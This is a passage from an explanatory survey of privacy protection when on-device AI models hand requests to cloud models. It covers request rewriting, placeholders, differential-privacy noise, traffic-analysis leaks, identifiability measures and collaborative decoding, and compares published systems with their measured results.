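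The PrivScope program checks the payload before it leaves the device. It splits the payload into separate facts and puts contact details, account numbers and payment data in a table that stays on the device. The local model then judges which of the remaining facts the cloud model needs. Facts from earlier tasks pass only if the current request explicitly depends on them, and facts of unknown origin never pass. PrivScope makes the facts that pass less specific where it can, for example by replacing an address with a city or "tooth pain" with "dental concern". When the cloud model returns a list of dentists, the controller uses the exact details on the device to choose among them.

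Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 invented medical-booking requests, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the local controller. They compared PrivScope with sending the payload unchanged, having the local model rewrite it, and redacting it with Microsoft's Presidio. They also had another AI model act as an attacker and try to recover the private details from each payload.

| Treatment | Tasks that revealed a sensitive fact | Average share of sensitive facts revealed | Attacker's accuracy | Task success with GPT-4o-mini |
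|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 87% |
| Rewriting by the local model | 97% | 63.2% | 39.6% | 86% |
| Presidio | 94% | 58.2% | 29.3% | 73% |
| PrivScope | 88% | 56.0% | 23.1% | 82% |

PrivScope made the attacker much less accurate, but it slightly reduced task success and took about three seconds per request on a laptop. Even with PrivScope, 88 per cent of tasks revealed at least one sensitive fact. The rates are high partly because the test required every request to contain sensitive facts word for word, so they don't estimate how often real users' data leaks.

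The results for stored data better show what a controller adds by itself. Without protection, the controller inserted an average of 5.1 per cent of the sensitive stored facts that the user had not mentioned in the request. PrivScope cut this to 0.3 per cent and reduced leakage from the user's profile from 17.7 per cent to zero.

The share of tasks that revealed a sensitive fact under PrivScope also varied with the local model, from 50 to 97 per cent across five models, mainly because some wrote longer and more detailed payloads to begin with. Updating the local model could therefore change what leaves the device even if the router and the filter stay the same.

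Each task in the experiment made only one call to the cloud. Seeam and colleagues argue that local planning reduces repeated exposure, but they did not measure an agent that sends its context to a cloud model at every step.

### How a long conversation exposes its first turn

Ordinary chats can also expose old information if each escalation carries the whole history. Suppose each turn has a probability q of escalating, independently of the others. The probability that something the user wrote in the first turn leaves the device within n turns is:

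1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the probability q that a turn escalates is 0.15, the probability of at least one escalation is 15 per cent after one turn, 39 per cent after three and 56 per cent after five. After ten turns it is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. On average, 1.5 of the ten turns escalate, but about 5.4 reach the cloud, because each escalation also sends all the earlier turns.

Turns in a real conversation are unlikely to be independent, since a conversation about a complicated legal problem may be hard throughout and one about recipes easy. This clustering lowers the 80 per cent figure. In the extreme case, where either every turn in a conversation escalates or none does, the probability of exposure stays at 15 per cent however long the conversation lasts. But a long history may no longer fit in the local model's context window, which makes later turns more likely to escalate.

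Developers can limit the exposure by sending less history. If the app sends only the current turn and the two before it, the first message can leave the device on only three turns, and the probability that it does falls to 39 per cent. This works only if the app does not also send a summary of the earlier turns, which might repeat the secret.

### Information about people who never agreed

The boiler thread contains the landlord's words as well as the tenant's, but only the tenant chose to use an assistant. The metadata can also involve other people. Apple says the data sent with a Siri request may include the names of people labelled in Photos, members of a shared home and the devices of family members.

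This matters most for encrypted chats, where people expect that nobody outside the conversation can read their messages. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains that end-to-end encryption is meant to keep everyone except the sender and intended recipients from learning anything about a message, even whether it contains a particular word. A summary is derived from the messages, so a provider that can read the summary breaks this guarantee even if it never stores the originals.

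They recommend processing such messages on the users' own devices where possible. They consider processing elsewhere compatible with end-to-end encryption only if no third party can see or use the content and the system uses it solely to fulfil that user's requests. An ordinary cloud model fails the first condition because the provider can read the content. A shielded system such as PCC meets it only if the shielding works well enough. Consent is also a problem because one member of a group cannot easily agree on behalf of the rest.

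According to EFF's guide, written before iOS 27, Apple or Google usually receives at least a temporary copy of a message that a user composes with Siri or Gemini. Apple said that Siri could read incoming messages aloud without sending their contents to Apple's servers. On Android, Gemini cannot read notifications by default, but users can grant it access. EFF found no technical barrier that would then prevent Google from accessing the text.

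In a group chat, any member's assistant can send everyone's messages off the device. If eight members' assistants each have an independent 10 per cent chance of sending the conversation to a cloud model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. A member who has turned off every AI feature on their own device has no control over whether the other members' assistants do this.

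### What a network observer can infer

Encryption hides the text of a cloud model's reply but reveals roughly how long each piece of it is. Many services stream replies a few words at a time as the model produces them. Common encryption methods add a fixed amount to the size of each piece, so an observer sees a sequence of sizes and delays that depends on the reply.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this pattern reveals the subject of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They sent the questions to 28 cloud models, recorded the encrypted replies, and trained classifiers to recognise the target topic from packet sizes and timing. They held back 20 of the 100 versions from training to test whether the classifiers could recognise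 new wordings.

For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they find with the share of their flags that are correct. They scored lower on Google's Gemini models (82 to 84 per cent) and Amazon's Nova models (71 to 78 per cent), perhaps because those models send more words at once.

An observer looking for a rare topic needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about 100 innocent conversations for each real one. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, for 17 models, an attacker could find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations at this ratio with no false alarms. The data are too limited to support that projection. The test used 11,716 unrelated questions, so a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of one in 5,000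 could have produced no false alarms by chance. At 10,000 to 1, that rate would flag two innocent conversations for each real one. The experiment also covered only one topic. It shows that encrypted replies can reveal a conversation's subject, but it is weaker evidence that they could be used for mass surveillance.

Adding random padding, grouping words together and inserting extra packets each reduced the attack's accuracy in tests, but none stopped it. Some providers have introduced countermeasures since the researchers warned them.

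In a hybrid system, the observer cannot see the requests that stay on the device. This protects those requests but also removes ordinary traffic that would have helped to hide the rest. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 13 per cent of all requests were sensitive, compared with 30 per cent of those that the difficulty router escalated. An observer of that system would see fewer conversations, but a larger share would be worth investigating.

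## Removing private information before a request is sent

When a request has to escalate, software on the device can still change the payload. In privacy-conscious delegation, the local model does this by rewriting the request:

1. The local model reads the original request and writes a new prompt without the private details.
2. The cloud model answers the new prompt.
3. The local model combines that answer with the original request, which has stayed on the device, and writes the final answer.

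For the boiler thread, the local model might send the cloud model a request for a polite but firm letter seeking a repair within a week, then add the private details itself. The letter can mention the child's asthma to strengthen the case without disclosing it to the cloud provider.

A good rewrite hides the private details without spoiling the answer, so researchers score both. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, defined the task and measured leakage as:

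leakage = private items found in the new prompt ÷ private items in the original request

If the thread contains five private items and the rewrite keeps one, leakage is 20 per cent. Another language model judges quality by comparing the final answer with the one that ChatGPT or GPT-4 gave to the unaltered request. It compares each pair in both orders, because such judges can favour an answer for its position, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. The quality score is the percentage of requests for which the final answer is judged at least as good.

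Li and colleagues compared both measures with people's judgements. On leakage, the majority agreed with the judge for 86 per cent of 50 prompts, and most disagreements were false alarms by the judge. On quality, people agreed with the judge only 65 to 71 per cent of the time, so a difference of a few points in the quality score may mean little.

### PAPILLON and the strength of the local model

PAPILLON was the first system built for this task. Its dataset, PUPA, contains 901 real exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. The exchanges come from three areas in which people openly reveal personal information: job and visa applications, financial and company matters, and quoted emails. The researchers tested PAPILLON on 237 exchanges and used some of the others to tune the local model's instructions.

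| Set-up | Quality (%) | Leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, unaltered request | 88.2 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini, private items blacked out | 77.2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone, nothing sent | 81.5 | 0 |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5 | 7.5 |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 24.9 |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.2 1B | 58.0 | 39.3 |

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama as the local model and GPT-4o-mini in the cloud, PAPILLON kept quality on 85.5 per cent of requests and leaked 7.5 per cent of private items. This was much better than blacking out the private items. But the same Llama model scored 81.5 per cent on its own, so using the cloud model added only four points. For most of these requests, staying on the device would have worked about as well and leaked nothing.

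The smaller models leaked far more. Llama 3.2 3B, which is about the size of Apple's smaller on-device model, passed on a quarter of the private items. Tuning the instructions cut the 8B model's leakage from 17.4 to 7.5 per cent but raised the 1B model's from 27.8 to 39.3 per cent. Newer models of the same size may do better, but the difficulty is inherent in delegation. A device escalates because its own model is too weak for the task, yet it relies on that same model to recognise what is private, preserve the meaning of the request and merge the answer.

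PAPILLON also sometimes removed too much. One user wanted a cover letter for a job at Wipro, but the rewritten prompt asked for a letter to "a company", which produced a worse answer. Another user wanted an email rewritten, but the cloud model received a prompt about cheap transport.

### Choosing which details to send

Some filters remove all information of a given type, such as names or diagnoses, regardless of what the request is for. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, give the example of a user with a peanut allergy. The cloud model needs this information to suggest snacks for a hike, but not to write a program that renames files.

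They built a set of 3,167 requests, with labels showing which details each task needs and which sensitive details it does not. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite requests by trial and error, using this reward:

- reward = −1, if any unneeded sensitive detail survives
- reward = (share of needed details kept)^α × brevity, otherwise

The exponent α is between 0 and 1, which gives more credit for the first few details kept than for later ones. The brevity factor is 1 until the rewrite exceeds a target length, and then it shrinks. A single leak cancels the reward, so the model cannot gain by leaking a detail to get a better answer. PRISM's routing gate, described earlier, was trained without such a penalty.

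One part of the test used medical exam questions with irrelevant personal details mixed in. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the final answers.

| Method | Correct answers (%) | Rewrites that leaked an unneeded detail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama alone, nothing sent | 60.7 | – |
| PAPILLON | 49.2 | 46.7 |
| Trained rewriter | 66.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, unaltered question | 79.5 | – |

Escalating through PAPILLON was less accurate and less private than not escalating. The trained rewriter improved on the local model but closed only about a third of the gap to GPT-4o.

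Huang and colleagues got less favourable results from a broader check, which used GPT-4o-mini to look for four kinds of leak: copied details, paraphrased details, details a reader could infer, and combinations of details that could identify someone. It found at least one leak in 68.4 per cent of the trained rewriter's prompts and 76.4 per cent of PAPILLON's. Some of these may be details the task needed, which the first measure excludes. Combinations were the most common kind of leak for both systems.

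Rewriting can also add false private details, and about 7 per cent of all the rewrites did so. In one, the trained model inserted a "pet Chihuahua" into a question about a child's heart test. Invented details reveal nothing true, but they can mislead the cloud model.

Some systems replace private details with invented ones instead of deleting them. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 384 prompts, each containing five sensitive statements, and had a separate model score the answers. When the user wanted a specific task done, replacing health details lowered the score by 14 points more than deleting them did. The researchers attribute this to the cloud model working from a false diagnosis. In personal conversations, replacing health details scored 1.6 points higher than deleting them, because the cloud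 model still had something to respond to.

Deleting a detail achieves little if another detail implies it. Liu and colleagues point out that the word "student" suggests studying, even if the user removes the sentence about studying. But their measurements don't show how common this is. They treat two details as redundant if deleting both lowers quality by less than the sum of the drops from deleting each separately. If the details were truly redundant, deleting both should lower quality by more than that sum, since deleting either one alone would not lower it while the other remained.

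### Placeholders and random noise

An agent often needs exact values, which paraphrasing removes. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang et al., 2026) uses typed placeholders instead. Suppose Alice has $1,234 in the bank, owes $1,000 in rent and wants to know what will be left. The device sends BALANCE and RENT in place of the amounts. The cloud model returns the instruction `subtract(BALANCE, RENT)`, and the device fills in the numbers and gets $234.

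For a longer task, PAAC works as follows:

1. The local model proposes a list of sensitive values, with a placeholder for each.
2. Ordinary code checks that reversing the replacements restores the original text. It adds the pairs to a table, or only those it can verify if the check fails, and makes the substitutions.
3. The cloud model plans the next step and outputs a tool call containing placeholders.
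4. Code on the device restores the real values and runs the tool.
5. The local model condenses the result, the device replaces any private values in it, and the cloud model receives the cleaned version.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the task is done. The table keeps every entry, so a value stays hidden for the rest of the task once the local model has detected it. A value that the local model misses goes to the cloud unchanged. The provider can also see from the placeholders that the user has a bank balance and pays rent, which Yuan and colleagues do not count as leakage. If the tool is an outside service, it receives the real values.

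The PAAC paper adapts PAPILLON and PRISM for agents and compares PAAC with the adapted versions. The table shows the share of private items that reached the cloud.

| Method | Airline bookings | Online retail | General research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILLON | 92% | 95% | 87% |
| PRISM | 55% | 42% | 50% |
| PAAC | 11% | 11% | 20% |

PAPILLON's leakage on PUPA was 7.5 per cent, but the two tests differ. The agent tasks depend on items such as order numbers and addresses, the local model had only 4 billion parameters, and PAPILLON was not designed to call tools. The comparison therefore favours PAAC, but it still shows that low leakage on single questions does not necessarily carry over to agents.

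Placeholders can also reduce performance. PAAC's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 89.8 per cent without protection to 58.5 per cent under the strictest privacy setting. Hiding a name also prevents the cloud model from using information it has associated with that name. If a city's name is replaced with CITY, the model cannot recommend museums there unless a tool on the user's side can look them up.

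PRISM, the older system, replaces private details at random. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, a user asks for a plan for a six-day trip to New York in August with a friend called Alice. The cloud model receives a request about a trip to Bibury Town in 2006 with a friend called Monday. It returns an outline (arrival on day one, exploring on day two, and so on), which the local model turns into a plan for New York using the original request.

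The noise follows a mathematical standard called local differential privacy, which limits how much an observer can learn from what the device sends. A random procedure M meets the standard with parameter ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output y:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

When ε is close to zero, every output is almost equally likely whatever the true input was. PRISM chooses from a list of K possible values and keeps the true one with probability:

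p = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

The method either keeps the true option or picks one of the others at random. It does this first for the type of detail, such as a place or a person, and then for the value, dividing ε between the two steps. The main experiments used 0.3 for the type and 0.7 for the value. With three types and three values, as in the New York illustration, the method keeps the true type 40 per cent of the time and, when it does, keeps the true value 50 per cent of the time, so the original detail would reach the cloud in about one case in five. This would happen less often with longer lists.

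PRISM's design contradicts its own formula in one place. To hide the type of a highly sensitive detail, it assigns more of ε to the type step. But p rises with ε, so the true type becomes more likely to be kept.

The guarantee covers only the details that PRISM finds and replaces, and it weakens when a device sends the same detail repeatedly, because the values of ε add up. If a device sends the same name ten times, with fresh noise and an ε of 1 each time, the total ε is 10, and the permitted ratio between the two probabilities rises from 2.7 to about 22,000.

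On 160 partly synthetic prompts, a judge model gave PRISM's answers an average of 6.88 out of 10, compared with 8.14 for the cloud model alone and 5.09 for the local model alone. Zhan and colleagues did not report trying to recover the hidden details. Noise can also make a calculation wrong. Yuan and colleagues note that if the device changes Alice's balance to $1,500 and her rent to $980, the cloud model may answer only $520, and the device cannot work back to the right amount.

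### Keeping long documents on the device

Rewriting a prompt helps little when the answer is somewhere in a 100-page report. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) keeps the document on the device and sends the question to a cloud model. The cloud model writes a short program that divides the document into chunks and pairs each chunk with a simple instruction, such as finding the total revenue for 2015. The device runs the program, and the local model works through the chunks, returning an answer with an explanation and a citation wherever it finds something relevant. The cloud model then combines these answers or writes another program.

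In an earlier version, the two models chatted freely, but the small model struggled with long texts and instructions that had several parts. Breaking up the work helped a lot. On financial, medical and scientific documents, an 8-billion-parameter local model answered 44.4 per cent of questions correctly by itself and 70.9 per cent with Minions. GPT-4o scored 72.4 per cent when it read the full documents, and Minions cost 18 per cent as much.

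Narayan and colleagues aimed to reduce cost, and they state that they do not address privacy. Much less text leaves the device, but the cloud model determines which facts the local model searches for. The most relevant facts may be the most private. If the tenant asks whether the landlord has broken the law, the cloud model might have the local model search for any mention of vulnerable occupants, and the answer would include the child's asthma. The device could filter the answers before sending them, but that would bring back the problems of rewriting. The device also has to run code written by the cloud model.

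### How harmless details identify a person

A detail that fits thousands of people can still help single one out when combined with other details. The usual measure of this risk is k-anonymity, where k is the number of people in a population who match everything disclosed.

In August 2026 the group behind PAPILLON added this measure to its system. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, use language models to list what a prompt discloses about a person and estimate how common each trait is among people who have the earlier ones. If N is the population and a₁, a₂ and so on are the traits, then:

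k = N × P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) × …

For example, suppose a city has a million residents, 1 per cent are nurses, 3 per cent of the nurses are pregnant, and 1 per cent of the pregnant nurses moved there from Norway. The first two traits narrow the group to 300 people and the third narrows it to 3, even though the user has not given a name, an employer or an address. To save computing time, the researchers treat some traits as independent, which can make k too low.

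They convert k to a score between 0 and 1:

score = log₂(k) / log₂(400,000,000)

The 400 million is a rough figure for the number of English speakers. In the example, adding the third trait lowers the score from 0.29 to 0.06.

Li and colleagues used the score, together with answer quality, to tune PAPILLON's instructions on 166 real requests in which people had disclosed something about themselves. They then tested the tuned instructions on the 237 PUPA requests. With Llama 3.2 3B as the local model, leakage of direct identifiers fell from 29 to 11 per cent and quality rose. But leakage rose from 25 to 36 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35 to 67 per cent with Qwen 2.5 7B. These increases were possible because the tuning did not penalise direct leakage.

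The anonymity score barely changed for most models. This may be because the software defaults to a population of 400 million when it cannot make an estimate. A rewrite can therefore get a perfect score because it reveals nothing identifying or because the estimate failed. The estimates also rely on population statistics that a language model learned in training, and the researchers have not checked the estimates against real data.

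*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by counting matches among 205,504 real emergency patients, whose records had identities removed. A local model handled each case and consulted cloud models acting as specialists, which could request more information. Another model then extracted the clinical facts from everything sent to the cloud, and the researchers counted the patients who matched. In one case, facts such as age, sex, vital signs and complaint matched only nine patients.

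Repeat visits make patients easier to identify. If 400 patients match the facts from a first visit and 300 match those from a second, perhaps only two match both. With Gemma 4 12B as the local model, ordinary delegation left 92 per cent of patients in a group of ten or fewer once the researchers linked their visits. Checking each message separately would miss this risk, because each message might fit hundreds of people.

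PrivMeSA trains the local model on the whole cloud-visible transcript of a visit, with this reward:

reward = accuracy + 0.5 × share of personal details withheld + 0.4 × anonymity

It also saves general medical advice from earlier consultations to the hospital's own system, so the local model can sometimes reuse an answer instead of asking again. This reduced messages to the cloud by 15 per cent. After training, no patient in the test fell into a group of ten or fewer, and accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with ordinary delegation.

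The test overstates the danger in one respect, because it gives the attacker a copy of the hospital's register, which a cloud provider would not normally have. It could also understate the danger, because a better model might extract more facts from the same messages, and finding no identifiable patients among 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

### Hiding the purpose of a request

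A request that identifies no one can still reveal what the user is doing. In *Ask Without Telling*, a health authority's question about medical supplies still suggested an emergency after all names and figures were removed. If the account belongs to a regional authority, the provider may also know where the emergency is.

Wang and colleagues divide task intent into context and operation. In a request about medical supplies, the context is the shortage, and the operation is sharing out a limited stock by priority. A company might want to hide only one of these. For example, the shortage may already be in the news while the rule for choosing which hospitals go short is still confidential.

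One defence is to hide the real request among decoys, which are plausible false requests. The provider still receives the real request, though, and the user pays for every decoy.

PriCon, the system in *Ask Without Telling*, sends a different problem whose solution the device can convert back. For a single type of supply, let hospital h need dₕ units, have priority wₕ and receive xₕ units from a total stock of B. If the harm from a shortage grows with its square, the task is to:

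minimise Σ wₕ × (dₕ − xₕ)², with 0 ≤ xₕ ≤ dₕ and Σ xₕ ≤ B

To hide only the context, PriCon recasts this problem in a different setting, such as sharing computer processors among jobs in a data centre. To hide the operation as well, it first turns the allocation into a search for the shortest route through a network. Each point represents the number of units handed out so far, and each link represents the amount given to the next hospital. The link's length is that hospital's weighted shortage.

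Suppose three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units, their priorities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there are 10 units to share. The route with the lowest total penalty goes from 0 to 6, then to 8, then to 10. Its penalty is 0.5 × 2² + 0.3 × 3² + 0.2 × 5² = 9.7. The hospitals should receive 6, 2 and 2 units, which are the sizes of the steps along the route.

The cloud model receives only a question about routing messages through a communications network, with placeholders for the numbers. It returns a general method for finding the cheapest route, and the device runs that method on the actual numbers. Before each request leaves the device, the local model checks whether it exposes private values or the request's real purpose, and whether the device can convert the answer back to the original problem. If the method fails on the device, the follow-up question must also be about message routing.

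Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks, including budgeting, logic puzzles and programming, with three models in the local role. They gave the cloud model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the whole transcript and asked it to guess the original intent. The table shows how often its first guess was right.

| Protection | Context | Operation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–98% | 95–99% | 95–98% |
| Private values removed | 93–96% | 95–99% | 93–96% |
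| 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 6–7% |
| 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 3–4% |
| PriCon, context only | 0% | 31–59% | 0% |
| PriCon, context and operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing private values made almost no difference. Adding decoys helped much more, but using 20 instead of 5 did not reliably hide the operation any better. With both parts protected, PriCon reduced correct first guesses to zero, and even five guesses almost never included the right answer. PriCon took about seven rounds of messages, compared with 36 to 40 for the 20-decoy method, and used roughly four to five times as many tokens as asking directly.

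Every method in the comparison, including direct consultation, solved all the tasks. PriCon therefore did not measurably worsen the answers, but tasks on which the cloud model sometimes failed would have been a harder test. The models in the local role were also stronger than those on most phones, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, runs on OpenAI's servers. Since PAPILLON leaked five times as much with a 1-billion-parameter model as with an 8-billion-parameter one, PriCon's results may not hold on a phone.

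The zeros also depend on the attacker, which, as in most of these studies, was a language model working from the text it received. A real provider could also use account details and earlier requests, learn which disguises PriCon tends to choose, and reanalyse stored transcripts when better models become available. Leakage to a determined provider could be higher than these tests suggest.

### When the cloud model needs the private facts

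Some requests cannot be disguised and still get a useful answer. Wang and colleagues say that PriCon is poorly suited to a question about the effects of a particular medicine, because the answer depends on which medicine it is. They suggest using a store of medical knowledge on the device instead.

How much removing a private fact affects the answer depends on the request. In tests by Liu and colleagues, deleting information about the user's relationships from requests to carry out a specific task lowered the answer score by about 14 points. Deleting financial details from requests for general information raised the score slightly, probably because the details were a distraction. A rewriter that removes sensitive information without considering the task will therefore seriously harm some answers.

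Suppose a tenant asks whether a cold, damp flat could trigger an asthma attack in a seven-year-old who uses a particular inhaler. The device can remove the address and the landlord's name, but the question is about the condition, the child's age and the medicine. The device can either answer with the weaker local model or send those facts and rely on the protection of the servers that receive them.

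## Leaks when two models write one answer together

Some researchers have tried collaborative decoding to avoid choosing between a weak local answer and sending private facts to the cloud. The local model reads the private document, the cloud model sees only the public question, and the two exchange signals as they write a single answer. Unlike rewriting, which happens once per request, this exchange continues throughout the answer. The document stays on the device, but the signals depend on it and can reveal what it contains.

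### How two models share one answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two models that share a vocabulary can therefore combine their probabilities for each token x:

p_combined(x) = w × p_cloud(x) + (1 − w) × p_local(x)

Suppose the tenant asks for a letter explaining why the boiler repair is urgent, and w is 0.3. The local model, which has read the emails, gives "asthma" a probability of 0.6 and "cold" 0.1. The cloud model, which has seen only the question, gives "asthma" 0.02 and "cold" 0.4. (These numbers are invented.) The combined scores are about 0.43 for "asthma" and 0.19 for "cold", so the letter mentions asthma.

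In cloud-side fusion, the device uploads its probabilities and the cloud combines them with its own, so the provider sees every word to which the local model gave a high probability. In edge-side fusion, the cloud sends its probabilities to the device, which combines them with its own and returns only the chosen token. The provider still learns the word "asthma", because the cloud model needs the text so far to predict the next token.

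Two models working together can give considerably better answers than either one alone. In *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) paired a local model of 1.5 billion parameters with a cloud model of 72 billion. The pair scored 59.6 per cent on medical questions, compared with 44.5 per cent for the better of the two models alone.

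Speculative decoding is another way to combine two models, which engineers invented to save time:

1. The small model drafts the next few tokens.
2. The large model calculates its own probabilities for all of them in one pass.
3. It accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for the token and q is the small model's.
4. At the first rejection, it substitutes a token of its own and discards the rest of the draft.

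If the small model gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the large model gives it 0.2, the system keeps the token one time in four. When it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from a distribution that corrects for the rejections, so the final text follows the large model's probabilities exactly. *Speculation at a Distance* (Lyu, Irukulapati and Champati, 2026) puts the usual speed-up at 1.5 to 3 times when both models share a server.

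Lv, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSteer*, adapted this method for personal data. Their local model drafts from the user's private history and a cloud model without that history checks the drafts. The normal rule would reject a private name such as "Gino's", because the cloud model has no reason to expect it. SpecSteer instead accepts a token with probability:

min(1, p_cloud / (λ × p_generic))

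Here p_generic is the local model's probability for the token when it cannot see the private history, and λ sets how strict the check is. If both models give "Gino's" an equally low probability, the ratio stays high enough for the name to be kept. The cloud has to receive the name to check it, so Lv and colleagues' statement that the user's context remains on the device throughout is true of the stored history but not of this name. They leave protecting output tokens to later additions.

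### How a rejected draft reveals a bank balance

A local model's draft can expose private information to the cloud provider even when the final answer contains none. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who has a bank statement on the device and asks whether a $5,000 transfer is possible. The local model drafts "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it". The cloud model, which has the question but not the bank statement, rejects the draft and answers "It depends on your balance." This answer doesn't help the user, and the provider has still received the exact balance.

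Redacting the question would not prevent this leak, because the local model writes the draft afterwards from the original statement. Checking the answers would not reveal it either.

To see how often this happens, Yuan, Du and colleagues hid a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents and asked for the code in half of them. With ordinary speculative decoding and private drafts, the code never appeared in an answer, but the full code reached the cloud in rejected drafts in 5 of the 48 sessions that asked for it. The researchers did not count partial codes. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 3 to 23 per cent. The test used ordinary speculative decoding, so it doesn't measure how much SpecSteer would leak.

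### The leakage ledger

ADLER, the system in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, never sends drafts. The cloud model streams its most likely continuation, up to eight tokens at a time, with the probabilities of its top 64 candidates at each position. The device chooses each token using these probabilities and the local model's reading of the document. When its choice differs from the cloud's token, the device sends back the answer so far, and the cloud continues from there. In the bank example, the cloud would receive "Yes" in place of its first word, "It".

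Every message to the cloud is therefore a piece of the answer. This removes the hidden leak, but the answer itself may still be private. Even "Yes" reveals to the provider that the account holds at least $5,000. So ADLER keeps a leakage ledger on the device, which records how much the document changed the device's choice of each token.

Let Q be the probabilities the device would use if it relied only on the cloud's reply, and P the probabilities it uses after taking the document into account. The charge is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far P is from Q:

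D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ P(x)^α × Q(x)^(1 − α), for α > 1

The sum runs over all tokens x. A higher order α puts more weight on tokens that the document makes much more likely. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the experiments used:

D₁(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose the cloud's reply gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1 and "It" 0.9, and the bank statement changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. This change uses 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36 nats, of the answer's budget. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) If the budget is 4 nats, 2.64 remain. For each token, the device lets the statement influence its choice as much as the remaining budget allows. Once the budget runs out, the device chooses the rest of the answer without using the statement.

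The budget only loosely limits how well the provider can guess a secret. A random six-digit code contains about 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the provider's chance of guessing it could be as high as 34 per cent, compared with one in a million for a blind guess. Keeping that chance below one in a thousand would require a budget of about 0.006 nats. Budgets also add up, so ten answers about the same document at 4 nats each could reveal up to 40 nats.

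In the test with hidden codes, with a budget of 4 or 16 nats, ADLER never put the code in an answer, although 16 nats is too large to guarantee this. With no limit, the code appeared in 46 of the 48 answers that should have contained it. The local model working alone included it in 47 and sent nothing to the cloud.

### Why limiting the answer is not enough

Some systems limit how far private data can change each token of the answer. This does not necessarily limit what the cloud learns, because the cloud may observe more than the answer. In the bank example, the answer does not depend on the balance, so the exchange would satisfy such a limit even though the draft contained the exact balance.

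The same problem can arise when the draft comes from the cloud. Suppose the cloud model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability and randomly drafts "no". The document shifts the device's probabilities to 60 per cent "yes" and 40 per cent "no", so the device sometimes replaces a "no" with "yes". For the answer alone, the divergence caused by this shift is about 0.02 nats. But the cloud also has the draft. Without the document, the device would have accepted every draft, so a single replacement proves that private information influenced the answer. Yuan, Du and colleagues show that the divergence for the draft and the answer together is infinite, however small the divergence for the answer alone.

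ADLER avoids this because the cloud always proposes its most likely token instead of drawing one at random. The device makes the random choice itself and keeps it private. The ledger's limit then covers the content of every message the cloud receives, but not the timing, which a network observer could also record.

### What the protection costs

Yuan, Du and colleagues measured how hiding every number from the cloud model affected accuracy on 300 school maths problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter cloud model and two smaller local ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the researchers accepted several answer formats.

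| Method | 0.5B local model | 1.5B local model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone, numbers hidden | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Local model alone | 41.0 | 67.0 |
| Cloud model writes a program, device runs it | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| ADLER, 16-nat budget | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| ADLER, no limit | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| Full problem sent to the cloud | 91.8 | 91.8 |

Without a limit, ADLER came close to the accuracy of sending everything, but its answers used an average of 72 nats with the smaller local model and 52 with the larger. These figures are upper bounds, so the answers may reveal less. Even a 16-nat limit is too loose to protect a six-digit code, yet under that limit ADLER did far worse than the local model alone.

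In the program method, as in PriCon and PAAC, the device applies the cloud model's procedure to the real values. The program method revealed nothing beyond the masked problem. With the larger local model, though, it was only two points more accurate than using that model alone.

Short answers about documents needed less of the budget. With the smaller local model and no limit, the median answer used 10 nats, so a 16-nat budget changed the scores little. But there was also less to gain from combining the models, as ADLER with that local model never clearly beat both the cloud model alone and the local model alone in the four main document tests.

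ADLER also takes longer because the device and the cloud exchange many messages. Using recorded message counts, the researchers estimated that a maths answer over a connection with a 100-millisecond round trip would need about 5.4 seconds of communication, compared with 0.1 seconds for an ordinary request and 29.6 seconds for sending one token at a time. These figures exclude computing time.

### How much private evidence the signals exposed

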